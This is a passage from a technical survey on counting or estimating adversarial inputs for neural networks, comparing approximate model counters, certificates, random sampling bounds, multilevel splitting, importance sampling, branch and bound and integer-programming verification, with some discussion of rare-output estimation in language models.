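NPAQ's formulas are so large because its solver accepts only clauses. Yang and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025 by building neuron constraints into the solver. For each neuron, the solver tracks how many literals are true and how many are undecided. It can infer values from these counts without extra variables. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true. If the solver has set the output to 0 and x₁ to 1, neither of the other literals can be true, so x₂ must be 1 and x₃ must be 0.

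The solver also directly handles the parity constraints that approximate counting requires. Yang and colleagues combined it with the ApproxMC algorithm to make ApproxMC-BNN, which they tested on 960 robustness queries from Baluta and colleagues. Each counter had 5,000 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory per query.

| Counter | Type of count | Form of the neurons | Queries finished |
|---|---|---|---|
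| PBCount | exact | weighted sums | 0 |
| Ganak | exact | clauses | 424 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate | weighted sums | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate | neuron constraints | 868 |

The last three counters use the same basic algorithm, so most of the difference between them probably comes from how they represent the neurons. ApproxMC finished 770 queries with clauses, and native constraints raised that number to 868. The gap between ApproxMC and Ganak, which both work on clauses, is much larger.

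Counting was still far harder than finding a single adversarial input. For each of the 960 queries, the new solver decided within 75 seconds whether such an input existed. In 125 cases there was none.

### What a certificate covers

A bug in the solver can make an estimate wrong without any visible sign. To guard against this, Tan and colleagues had the counter write a certificate that a separate program can check. The counter and the checker receive the same random bits from a trusted source, so they construct the same parity constraints. For each round, the certificate records

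- the number m of constraints that the counter used;
- enough solutions to show that m − 1 constraints leave at least as many as the threshold;
- all the solutions that are left after m constraints.

The checker tests each solution. It also obtains and checks a proof that no solutions are missing from the last list. Adding a constraint can only remove solutions, so these checks are enough to confirm both m and the round's estimate. The counter may call the solver many times while it searches for m, but the checker needs at most one proof of completeness per round.

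Tan and colleagues separately proved that the algorithm delivers its guarantee, which checking a run in this way does not show. They did this proof once, rather than for each run, in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

A certified estimate can still be wrong, because the certificate confirms that the algorithm ran correctly with the given random bits, but those bits may produce a poor estimate. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a formula has 180 solutions and the certified estimate is 184. With δ = 0.2, up to a fifth of runs could produce certified estimates outside the tolerance. The certificate also applies only to the formula, so it cannot detect a mistake in translating the trained network's real-valued parameters into thresholds.

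When the neurons are written as clauses, certificates become very large because each solution must include the values of all the extra variables. On the 960 queries, the earlier certifying counter produced 663 estimates within the time limit, but the checker could confirm only 41. With native neuron constraints, Yang and colleagues obtained 832 estimates and confirmed 827. On queries that both methods certified, the new method was 218 times faster on average.

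Certification also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver replaces the neuron's literals with their negations so that the constraint keeps the form "at least k". It did not make the same change in its records of which literals to watch, so its totals and conclusions could be wrong. Yang and colleagues say the error would have been hard to find by ordinary testing.

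Tan and colleagues had already found other problems in the older software. The solver mishandled some parity constraints, the random bits were slightly biased, and certain random seeds could cause an endless loop. One step in the published proof of the guarantee also needed the added condition that ε is at most 1. The comparison with exact counts shows no sign that these problems seriously affected NPAQ's estimates.

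### Decision diagrams on the same benchmark

One tool based on decision diagrams, PBCount, has been run on the 960 queries, and it finished none of them. *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (Yang and Meel, 2023) presents PBCount as a general tool for counting the solutions of constraints on weighted sums of bits. It uses algebraic decision diagrams, whose leaves can hold any numbers, not just 0 and 1. It solved 1,513 other problems, compared with 1,013 for the best earlier method.

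PBCount's failure is not good evidence about BNNQuanalyst. PBCount receives a list of constraints that doesn't show which neurons belong to which block, so unlike BNNQuanalyst, it cannot exclude values that never occur. Without input propagation, BNNQuanalyst also failed on networks of this size, even at radius 2.

Nobody seems to have published results for BDD4BNN or BNNQuanalyst on this benchmark, and Yang and colleagues do not mention either tool. Someone could test them, because the networks and formulas can be downloaded from *NPAQ Benchmarks* (2019). Until someone does, the result of 868 against 424 shows that approximate counting is better than general-purpose exact counters, but not whether it is better than exact methods designed for BNNs.

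BNNQuanalyst would probably do better than Ganak. The benchmark appears to consist of the 480 robustness queries on the original networks and the 480 on the adversarially trained ones. If so, 600 of its regions are balls of radius 2. Three-quarters of the queries are on networks with the same layer sizes as those in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. For 540 of these queries, the inputs differ from the centre in at most three bits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, analysing such regions with CUDD took less than 90 seconds on average. The remaining queries are harder to predict, because the largest architecture has 200 neurons in its first block, twice as many as any network on which BNNQuanalyst has been tested.

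Enumeration would probably finish the whole benchmark. The largest regions contain 75.3 million inputs, and all 960 together contain about 9.5 billion. The largest network needs four to five times as much arithmetic per input as 100:100:10, so one core might process about 200,000 inputs per second. At that speed, the longest query would take just over six minutes and all 960 about 13 hours. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing solvers, but none of its queries requires approximate counting. Enumeration is infeasible for the trojan and fairness queries, but Yang and colleagues report no results for them.

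## When is random sampling enough, and when does it fail?

Random sampling can estimate the adversarial fraction without a diagram, a formula or any knowledge of the weights. It works well when adversarial inputs make up a thousandth of the region, or even a hundred-thousandth. Much rarer ones require too many samples, and sampling cannot prove that there are none.

### How many samples an estimate needs

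Let p be the true fraction of adversarial inputs and p̂ the fraction among N independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large additive error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2e^(−2Nη²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough to draw

N = ln(2/δ)/(2η²)

samples. An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many.

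The same 18,445 samples are enough whatever the size of the network or the region, even if the region contains 2^784 inputs. A larger network only makes each sample slower to evaluate. When estimating fractions for many images together, the number of samples needed per image grows slowly with the number of images. With about 53,000 samples per image, the estimates for 1,000 images are all within one percentage point of the true fractions with 95% confidence.

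The samples have to be uniform. In a region with free bits, we toss a fair coin for each free bit. In a Hamming ball, we draw the number of flips i with probability C(n, i) divided by the size of the ball, then flip i bits chosen at random. If every number of flips were equally likely, we would sample inputs near the centre far too often.

For a relative error, a Chernoff bound gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ εp) ≤ 2e^(−Npε²/3)

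for ε up to 1, so it is enough to draw N = 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p) samples. Here the fraction itself matters, because Np is the number of adversarial inputs we expect to find. A relative error of 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,107 of them. The last column of the table assumes a million runs per second, as in the earlier estimate for a small network on one core.

| Adversarial fraction | Samples, additive error of 1 point | Samples, relative error of 10% | Time for a relative error of 10% |
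|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18,445 | 11,067 | 0.01 seconds |
| 0.1% | 18,445 | 1.1 million | 1.1 seconds |
| One in a million | 18,445 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| One in a billion | 18,445 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |

In the last two rows, an estimate within one percentage point is easy to get but useless, since the answer "zero" is already that accurate. Enumeration can also take less computation than sampling. In a ball of radius 4 around a 100-bit image, estimating the fraction to within a relative error of 10% takes more samples than there are inputs if the fraction is below about 0.03%.

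We do not know p in advance, so we cannot calculate N from the second formula. Instead, we can keep drawing until we have found a fixed number of adversarial inputs, then estimate p by dividing that number by the number of draws. Chernoff bounds show that 14 adversarial inputs are enough for NPAQ's usual tolerance, which is a factor of 1.8 with a probability of at least 80%.

If a fraction p of inputs is adversarial, the probability that N random samples contain none of them is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). At p = 3/N, this bound is e^(−3), just under 5%. So if N samples contain no adversarial inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N.

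### A case where a hundred samples are enough

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an average of 996,677 (24%) of the 4,087,976 inputs in a ball of radius 4 were adversarial for the network 100:100:10. NPAQ took 4,090 seconds on average to estimate the count. BNNQuanalyst computed it exactly in 38 seconds with 39 workers, or 576 seconds with one.

When the true fraction is 24%, NPAQ's guarantee allows estimates between 13.5% and 43.9%. By the Chernoff bounds, 73 random samples are enough to meet that guarantee. With 100 samples, the actual probability of an estimate outside this range is below 1%, and the network processes them in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

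The 24% is an average over 30 images, and some balls have lower fractions. The same guarantee takes about 1,800 samples at a fraction of 1% and 18,000 at 0.1%, and drawing either number takes far less than a second. At a fraction of 24%, reducing the relative error to 1% with 95% confidence takes about 454,000 samples, or half a second, compared with about four seconds for enumerating the ball.

Sampling can also rank networks whose fractions are too close for NPAQ's guarantee to separate. The average fraction at radius 4 is 24.4% for 100:100:10 and 26.8% for 100:50:20:10. About 15,500 samples per network, spread evenly over the 30 images, are enough to tell with 95% confidence which is higher.

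The same holds for regions too large for both enumeration and diagrams. For the trojan network that gave the attacker's label to 0.19% of the images with the trigger, about 9,200 samples would be enough to estimate that share with the same guarantee as NPAQ's. Even the rarest label in the exact counts for 784:30:50:50:50:10 needs only about 380,000 samples, though the network gives it to just one input in 22,000 around the image of a 5.

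### A case where a million samples are not enough

For the network 784:50:50:50:50:10 and one image of a 0, the diagram proves that none of the 15.7 billion inputs in the ball of radius 4 is adversarial.

Suppose we instead draw a million inputs from this ball and all of them are clean. We can then say with 95% confidence that the adversarial fraction is below three in a million. Three millionths of 15.7 billion is about 47,000, so the ball could still contain tens of thousands of adversarial inputs. To bring the limit down to a single input, we would need 47 billion samples, three times the number of inputs in the ball. Even without repeated draws, we would have to check 95% of the inputs to have a 95% chance of finding a lone adversarial one, which is nearly as much work as checking them all.

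The remaining doubt may not matter if errors come from random noise, but it does if an attacker can choose the pixels.

A SAT solver can also prove that no adversarial inputs exist, by showing that the formula for "this input is adversarial" has no solution. NPAQ's first step tries this, but on this network at radius 4 it succeeded for only three of the 30 images and ran out of time on the image of a 0. The solver with native neuron constraints is much faster, though the published tests cover only networks with 100 inputs.

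### Testing a threshold instead of estimating

Someone who has to check a network against a safety standard may only need to know whether its failure rate is below a limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this called PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" if the failure rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, in each case with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the rate is between θ and θ + η, PROVERO may return either answer.

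PROVERO can save samples because a fraction far from the threshold is easy to recognize. Its basic test takes two values θ₁ < θ₂ and decides between "at most θ₁" and "more than θ₂". It draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples and compares the observed fraction with a cut-off between the two values. The further apart they are, the fewer samples the test takes. PROVERO starts with widely spaced pairs on either side of the threshold and halves the spacing until one of the tests settles the question. If none does, it tests θ against θ + η directly. It divides δ among all the tests it might run, so that the probability of a wrong answer stays below δ overall.

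Baluta and colleagues calculate that estimating the fraction would take over 55 million samples with a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. PROVERO needs only 4,246 if the true fraction is 30%. The 55 million figure comes from a loose bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives 9.2 million for the same decision, which is still more than 2,000 times as many as PROVERO needs.

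When the threshold is very small, PROVERO's search for an easier question can take more samples than it saves. With a threshold of 0.01% and a margin of 0.1 points, PROVERO took 80,424 samples on average, which the paper presents as 687 times fewer than estimation. Testing the two hypotheses directly would take about 19,000 by the formula above. Most of the reported saving therefore comes from a bound that accounts for how small the fraction is, and the search cancelled part of that saving.

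PROVERO ran on 33 MNIST networks and on five large networks for colour photographs, which have 15 to 50 million hidden units. It reached an answer in over 95% of cases, within ten minutes per image on the MNIST networks and about half an hour on the large ones. NPAQ could not process any of these networks because it works only on BNNs. ERAN, a tool that proves robustness by calculating limits on a network's possible outputs, timed out on all five large networks. On the MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images when each pixel could change by more than 0.05.

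However, PROVERO solves an easier problem than ERAN. When ERAN succeeds, it proves that there are no adversarial inputs, but PROVERO can show only that they are probably rarer than a chosen limit.

Adversarial inputs tend to be easier for an attacker to find where they are more common. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest perturbation at which PROVERO certified that fewer than 0.1% of inputs were adversarial, and compared it with the smallest perturbation at which each of two standard attacks succeeded. The average correlation was 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for the other. On individual networks it ranged from 0.39 to 0.99, so a low fraction of adversarial inputs is some evidence that a network resists attack, but a poor substitute for running the attacks.

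### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It needs a score that shows how close an input is to being adversarial. A natural choice is the output for the best rival class minus the output for the correct class, which reaches zero when the label changes. The algorithm then works as follows:

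1. Draw a set of inputs from the region, for example 10,000, and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 10% reach. This gives a first factor of 0.1.
3. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, for example 1,000, and reject any step that takes it below the level. The copies spread out over the part of the region above the level.
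5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher levels until a level reaches zero, and multiply the factors.

If the first five levels each keep 10% of the inputs and 30% of the last set are adversarial, the estimate is 0.1⁵ · 0.3, or three in a million.

Each round of moves takes 10,000 · 1,000 = 10 million runs of the network, and plain sampling doesn't need these runs. The table compares the two methods at equal accuracy, under the optimistic assumption that the moves produce independent samples at every level.

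| Adversarial fraction | Levels | Runs, splitting | Runs, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3 | 20 million | 370,000 |
| One in a million | 6 | 50 million | 185 million |
| One in a billion | 9 | 80 million | 123 billion |

Splitting saves time only when the fraction is well below one in a thousand, but its advantage grows quickly as the fraction shrinks further. With shorter walks, it starts saving time at larger fractions. Webb and colleagues found that walks of 100 steps did about as well as walks of 1,000 on a small network when they kept 10% of the inputs at each level.

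They tested it on 500 properties of this network, which predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had proved that 172 of the properties had violations and 328 had none. Splitting found violations for exactly those 172. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with ten billion samples per property. They also report that splitting took 3 seconds and plain sampling took 3 minutes, but a few thousand samples would have been enough for the more common violations. On larger networks, including one with two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever plain sampling was feasible.

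The theoretical guarantee is weak. The estimate is unbiased if the score varies continuously and the moves sample perfectly from each level, but neither condition holds exactly in practice. There is also no bound like Hoeffding's on the error of a single run. If splitting finds an adversarial input, running the network on that input proves it is adversarial. If no adversarial input exists, the algorithm would keep raising the level forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero therefore does not prove that there are no adversarial inputs.

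Splitting can miss adversarial inputs when the score does not rise as inputs get closer to them. For example, a trojan might react only to a complete trigger pattern, so an input with most of the pattern scores no higher than any other. The algorithm would then discard the inputs closest to triggering the trojan. Unless NP = RP, no choice of score can avoid this for every BNN in polynomial time.

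In BNNs, many inputs also share the same score, because the difference between two class sums changes only in steps of four. If more than 10% of the inputs tie at the highest score, a new level may exclude very few of them or none. Webb and colleagues did not test BNNs, so it is unclear how much these ties matter.

### Drawing more samples where the failures are

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, and corrects for this with weights. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, a failure at x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average is still an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, as long as q(x) is positive for every failure.

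Suppose we suspect that flipping one particular pixel causes most errors in a ball of radius 4 around a 100-bit image. That pixel is flipped in 4% of the ball's inputs. If we take 99% of our samples from those inputs, failures that involve the pixel turn up almost 25 times as often, so we correct for this by giving each a weight of 0.04. The remaining 1% of samples cover the other 96% of the ball, so a failure there gets a weight of 96, about 2,400 times as much. If such failures exist but are rare, most runs will miss them and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will give one that is far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models, where a new sampling distribution may make failures more common overall but still cover some of them too thinly.

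Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on three small language models. They estimated how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction for a random input text. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had only 65,536 runs, so few that plain sampling would find almost no examples.

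Two of the methods used importance sampling, following the model's gradients to find texts that made the token more likely. Two others used activation extrapolation, which doesn't search for examples. The better of these splits the vectors just before the model's output into two components and recombines the components from different runs as if they were independent. It makes n² artificial vectors from n runs and counts how many would produce the token. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches did better than plain sampling.

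Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples, which can be impossible. They mention a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

Importance sampling and extrapolation have since turned out to be less reliable than the first results suggested. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected these zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a user would not know. Extrapolation never returned zero but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

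Parulekar and Liu instead apply multilevel splitting to the model's internal vectors, where small moves are easier to make than in text. Their estimates are closer to the truth on average than those from extrapolation, but more scattered. They do better than extrapolation on most measures that penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, and worse when underestimates are penalized much more heavily. Splitting also needs a model of how the internal vectors are distributed, and errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

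### Using the network's structure

Random sampling looks only at a network's inputs and outputs, and ignores information in the weights that could reduce the work. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. The simplest version tracks means and variances. More accurate versions add covariances and then higher cumulants, which describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve.

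For networks with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time on the order of n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time on the order of n/ε² when the required error is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, where plain sampling is weakest.

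The networks in these results have random weights and a fixed depth, and their inputs follow a bell-curve distribution. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so it may not hold for any particular trained network. For a BNN, the first step would be easy, because the number of true literals at a neuron has a simple exact distribution over all inputs. But neurons that read the same inputs depend on one another, and training can make these dependencies strong. Wu and colleagues do not test BNNs, so it is an open question whether such a method could beat sampling on a trained one.

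### Statistical estimates for language models

Work on language models also relies on samples. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) estimate how often replacing words with similar ones changes a model's classification of a sentence. Their method, RoMA, generates up to 1,000 variants and records the model's confidence in the runner-up class for each. It checks whether these values follow a bell curve, transforms them if they don't, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the label changes.

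To validate RoMA, Levy and colleagues compared it with an exact counting algorithm on small networks and found errors of at most 1%. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the exact algorithm did not finish within 24 hours, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes. If the 1% means one percentage point, plain sampling would match that accuracy with 18,445 runs, without assuming a curve. The assumption is useful only for failures too rare to appear in the sample, and agreement to within one point does not show whether RoMA estimates those accurately.

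A language model that chooses its words at random can also fail on one run and not on the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 random answers was harmful. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples, they altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common and then applied importance sampling. This method matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples with no harmful answers show only that the probability is below 0.6%. The comparison with plain sampling is weak for probabilities that small,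 because 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average.

Other audits compare a model's answers before and after a change to the prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) tests whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain, and finds that smaller models' answers vary more when the prompt assigns the model an irrelevant role.

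Drawing many samples from a language model takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests with a million samples for each of 50 prompts per configuration. The full set of tests took about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics processors.

### The methods side by side

For a BNN, the choice of method depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is and whether the analyst needs proof that it never occurs.

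| Method | Guarantee | What determines the cost | Rare behaviour | Can it prove a count of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Exact count | Number of inputs in the region | No harder than common behaviour | Yes |
| Binary decision diagram | Exact count | Size of the largest intermediate diagram | No harder than common behaviour | Yes |
| Approximate model counting | Within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ | How hard the formula is for the solver | Little effect on the time | Yes, if the solver finishes |
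| Plain sampling | Additive error of at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ | Number of samples and time per run | Samples needed for a given relative error grow as 1/p | No |
| Multilevel splitting | Unbiased under ideal conditions, with no error limit for a single run | Number of levels, samples and moves | Works if the score leads towards it | No |

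## Can proved bounds or simpler networks take the analysis further?

Sampling cannot prove that a count is zero, and exact counting can do so only for small networks. Researchers have tried to get past this limit by computing a range that provably contains the count, and by training networks that are easier to analyse.

### Splitting the region

Branch and bound divides the input region into parts until it can prove something about each one. Let the margin of an input be the score of the correct class minus the score of the best rival. For each part, the method works as follows:

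1. Calculate a lower and an upper limit on the margin over the whole part.
2. If the lower limit is above zero, every input in the part is safe. If the upper limit is below zero, every input in it is adversarial. Add the size of the part to the matching total.
3. Otherwise, split the part in two and repeat.

The number of adversarial inputs lies between the adversarial total and the size of the region minus the safe total. We can stop at any time and report this range. If no undecided parts remain, the count is exact. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes this loop for yes/no questions and then adapts it to probabilities.

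The small network worked by hand earlier, which outputs class A when y₁ or y₂ is true, shows the method at work. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to calculate limits, works out the possible values of each neuron separately. Suppose we split the eight inputs into four parts:

| Part | Inputs | What the limits prove |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 2 | y₁ is true, so the class is A |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | y₂ is true, so the class is A |
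| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 2 | y₁ and y₂ are false, so the class is B |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 2 | Nothing yet |

If we stop here, we have proved that class A contains between four and six inputs. Splitting the last part on x₂ shows that both of its inputs are in class A, so the exact count is six.

Every input with x₁ = 1 is in class A, so that half should not have needed splitting on x₂. The split is necessary because interval arithmetic does not account for the connection between the neurons. When x₁ is 1, y₁ and y₂ can each be false, but not both at once. Tighter bounds would reduce the number of parts but take longer to calculate for each part.

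### Counts for ReLU networks

Most of this work concerns ordinary networks with real-valued weights and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) count unsafe inputs by running an existing yes/no verifier twice on each part of the input space, once to look for an unsafe input and once for a safe one. If it finds both, they split that part in half. They prove that the counting problem is #P-complete. Their exact method reached its 24-hour limit on a network with only five inputs and 64 hidden neurons.

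CountingProVe therefore follows only one randomly chosen path through the splits. It draws some unsafe inputs, splits the region at their median so that about half lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. Once the remaining part is small enough to count exactly, it scales the result back up. The average result is 2^(−β) times the true fraction, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that one round's result is too high is at most 2^(−β). With β = 0.02, this limit is 98.6%, so a single round gives almost no guarantee. But the smallest of 350 results is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−0.02 × 350), or 0.8%, so it serves as a lower bound. Doing the same for safe inputs gives an upper bound.

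In 2025, Levy and colleagues re-implemented the exact method and finished the five-input networks in about an hour each. The table shows results for some of the networks in both papers. The first three have two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the last, a controller for avoiding aircraft collisions, has six hidden layers of 50.

| Inputs | Exact, 2023 | Exact, 2025 | CountingProVe | Unsafe fraction, CountingProVe |
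|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 minutes | 13 minutes | 42 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% |
| 5 | over 24 hours | 44 minutes | 122 minutes | 8.4% to 13.2% |
| 10 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 300 minutes | 74.3% to 77.2% |
| 5 (aircraft) | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 246 minutes | 0.5% to 5.0% |

For the two-input network in the table, the exact unsafe fraction is 20.78% in the first paper and 20.88% in the second. The inputs are real numbers, so a program has to stop splitting the input space at some resolution, and the two programs probably stopped at different ones. BNNs with binary inputs avoid this problem because the smallest possible part is a single input.

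CountingProVe's range is a statistical estimate, and plain sampling gives a better one. About 12,000 random inputs are enough for a range three percentage points wide with 99% confidence. For the aircraft network in the table, a later paper by the same group reports that a million samples took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 0.75% for the unsafe fraction. The error in that estimate is below 0.2 percentage points with 99% confidence.

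That later paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), presents ε-ProVe, a method that lists the safe parts of a region. It tests 3,500 random inputs in each part and accepts the part if all of them are safe. An accepted part may still contain unsafe inputs, but with 99.9% confidence they make up at most 0.5% of it. On the same aircraft network, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to list 2,462 parts that cover 97.5% of the region. It also handled a robot controller with 22 inputs in about a minute. Unlike a sampled fraction, the list shows where the safe inputs are.

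*PREMAP* (2024) calculates safe parts instead of testing them. In each part, it replaces the network with linear functions that bound the network's output. Inputs are provably safe wherever a linear lower bound on the margin is positive, so the method can accept a slice of a part without proving the rest. Its successor, PREMAP2, described in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), handles convolutional networks and attacks that alter a patch of an image. PREMAP2 also provides confidence intervals, which are useful because the exact volume of a region with many slanted sides is #P-hard to compute.

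### Would splitting work for BNNs?

None of these tools for ReLU networks seems to have produced counts for BNNs, but the method would carry over easily. We can split a Hamming ball by choosing a pixel. The inputs where it is unchanged form a ball of the same radius over the other pixels, and those where it is flipped form a ball whose radius is smaller by one. For 100 bits and radius 4, the two parts contain 3,926,176 and 161,800 of the original 4,087,976 inputs. If a part still allows r flips, a first-block neuron's sum can change by at most 2r, so any neuron whose sum is more than 2r from its threshold has a fixed output on that part.

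For the networks on which exact counting is hardest, however, the number of parts would be very large. If every path in the search tree tests the pixels in the same order as a decision diagram, merging the tree's identical subtrees turns it into a diagram. The tree therefore needs at least as many splits as the reduced diagram has nodes, apart from the few hundred nodes that describe the ball. For the network 100:100:10 and balls of radius 4, it needs at least about 625,000 splits on average, or one for every 6.5 inputs in the ball. Choosing the pixel separately for each part might reduce the number, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

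Splitting would work better where the label rarely changes, because it could prove large parts safe at once. But the width of the range depends on how many inputs remain undecided. To count a label that occurs once in 22,000 inputs to within about 10%, we would have to reduce the undecided parts to roughly one in 220,000 inputs.

*FocusBranch* (2026), which covers attacks that change a limited number of pixels, splits regions very similar to Hamming balls. It proves that the smaller regions together contain exactly the same inputs as the original region. This is enough for a yes/no answer, since the whole region is safe if all the smaller ones are. For a count, the smaller regions must also not overlap, or some inputs would be counted twice.

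### More than one bit per value

Networks for small devices often use 8-bit numbers instead of single bits. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues present VerQ2, a tool that counts the inputs such networks misclassify. It treats the network as a program and follows every possible path through it. Each neuron's value can be zero, the largest number the format allows, or between the two. A solver discards impossible combinations of these three cases, and VerQ2 counts the misclassified inputs on each remaining path. The constraints include the rounding after each multiplication, so the count applies to the network as it actually runs.

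VerQ2 counts the inputs on a path by having the solver find one, adding a constraint that rules it out, and repeating until none are left. The size of the region therefore matters much less than the number of misclassified inputs. Downing and colleagues tested 16 small networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. They let 11 measurements vary and ran ten tests per network, each with a 30-minute limit.

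| Result | Tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count of zero | 114 | 56 seconds |
| Exact count above zero | 5 | 74 seconds |
| Lower bound on the count | 41 | 18 minutes |

VerQ2 found exactly 374 misclassified inputs in one region of 2.95 billion. These would be hard to detect by sampling, because they make up only about one input in eight million. Downing and colleagues estimate that enumeration would take 22 to 25 hours per region. The regions whose sizes they list contain three to four billion inputs, which suggests a speed of about 40,000 inputs per second. A better program could probably check such small networks much faster, but even at a million inputs per second it would need about an hour per region.

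When misclassified inputs are common, VerQ2's lower bound can be far too low. For one region of 3.86 billion inputs, it proved only that at least 10,179 are misclassified. Downing and colleagues also ran the sampling method PROVERO on the 41 unfinished tests. VerQ2's lower bound on the proportion of misclassified inputs averaged 5.6 percentage points below PROVERO's. In a region of 3.86 billion inputs, that difference is about 216 million inputs. Sampling is therefore better suited to regions with many errors, where it needs few runs, while VerQ2 finishes when there are few errors or none.

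Their example of two networks also shows that the choice of region can change which network appears more robust. In one region of 1,089 inputs, the first network misclassified 12 and the second 273. Over 11 regions, however, the second classified 95.4% of inputs correctly on average, compared with 90.4% for the first.

### How far yes/no verification scales

Proving that a BNN has no adversarial inputs in a region is possible for much larger networks than counting those inputs. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, treat the proof as an optimization problem, in which they look for the input in the region that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one. If that lead is zero or less, the region has no adversarial inputs.

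Kim and Luedtke simplify the problem layer by layer. First they find neurons whose output is the same for every input in the region. Then they look for pairs of neurons that cannot take certain values together. In the small network above, for example, y₁ and y₂ are not both false when x₁ is 1, and knowing this would have made the extra split unnecessary. They skip this second search in the first layer, where they expect to find few such pairs in dense networks.

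They tested nine networks on full-size greyscale MNIST images. They measured the size of a change by adding up the changes to all pixels, where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. The table shows the largest change, averaged over ten images, for which each method proved within an hour that the label stays the same. The older method solves a separate problem for each wrong class.

| Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Older method | Kim and Luedtke's method |
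|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 92.5% | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 95.8% | 1.60 | 6.28 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 96.3% | 2.95 | 5.45 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 97.7% | 0.64 | 3.88 |

The largest of these networks has 1,100 hidden neurons, while the largest fully binarized network in the exact counting experiments had 200 and was 87% accurate. The regions are also far larger. With 256 shades of grey, a total change of up to 3.88 allows more than 10^500 different images.

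But this gives a count only when there are no adversarial inputs, and Kim and Luedtke themselves describe counting as a different problem.

We could count the adversarial inputs by repeating the search and excluding each one found, as VerQ2 does, but this is slow when there are many. The average ball of radius 4 for the network 100:100:10 contains about a million adversarial inputs. Even if each search took only five milliseconds, finding them all would take almost an hour and a half, while enumerating the ball should take about four seconds.

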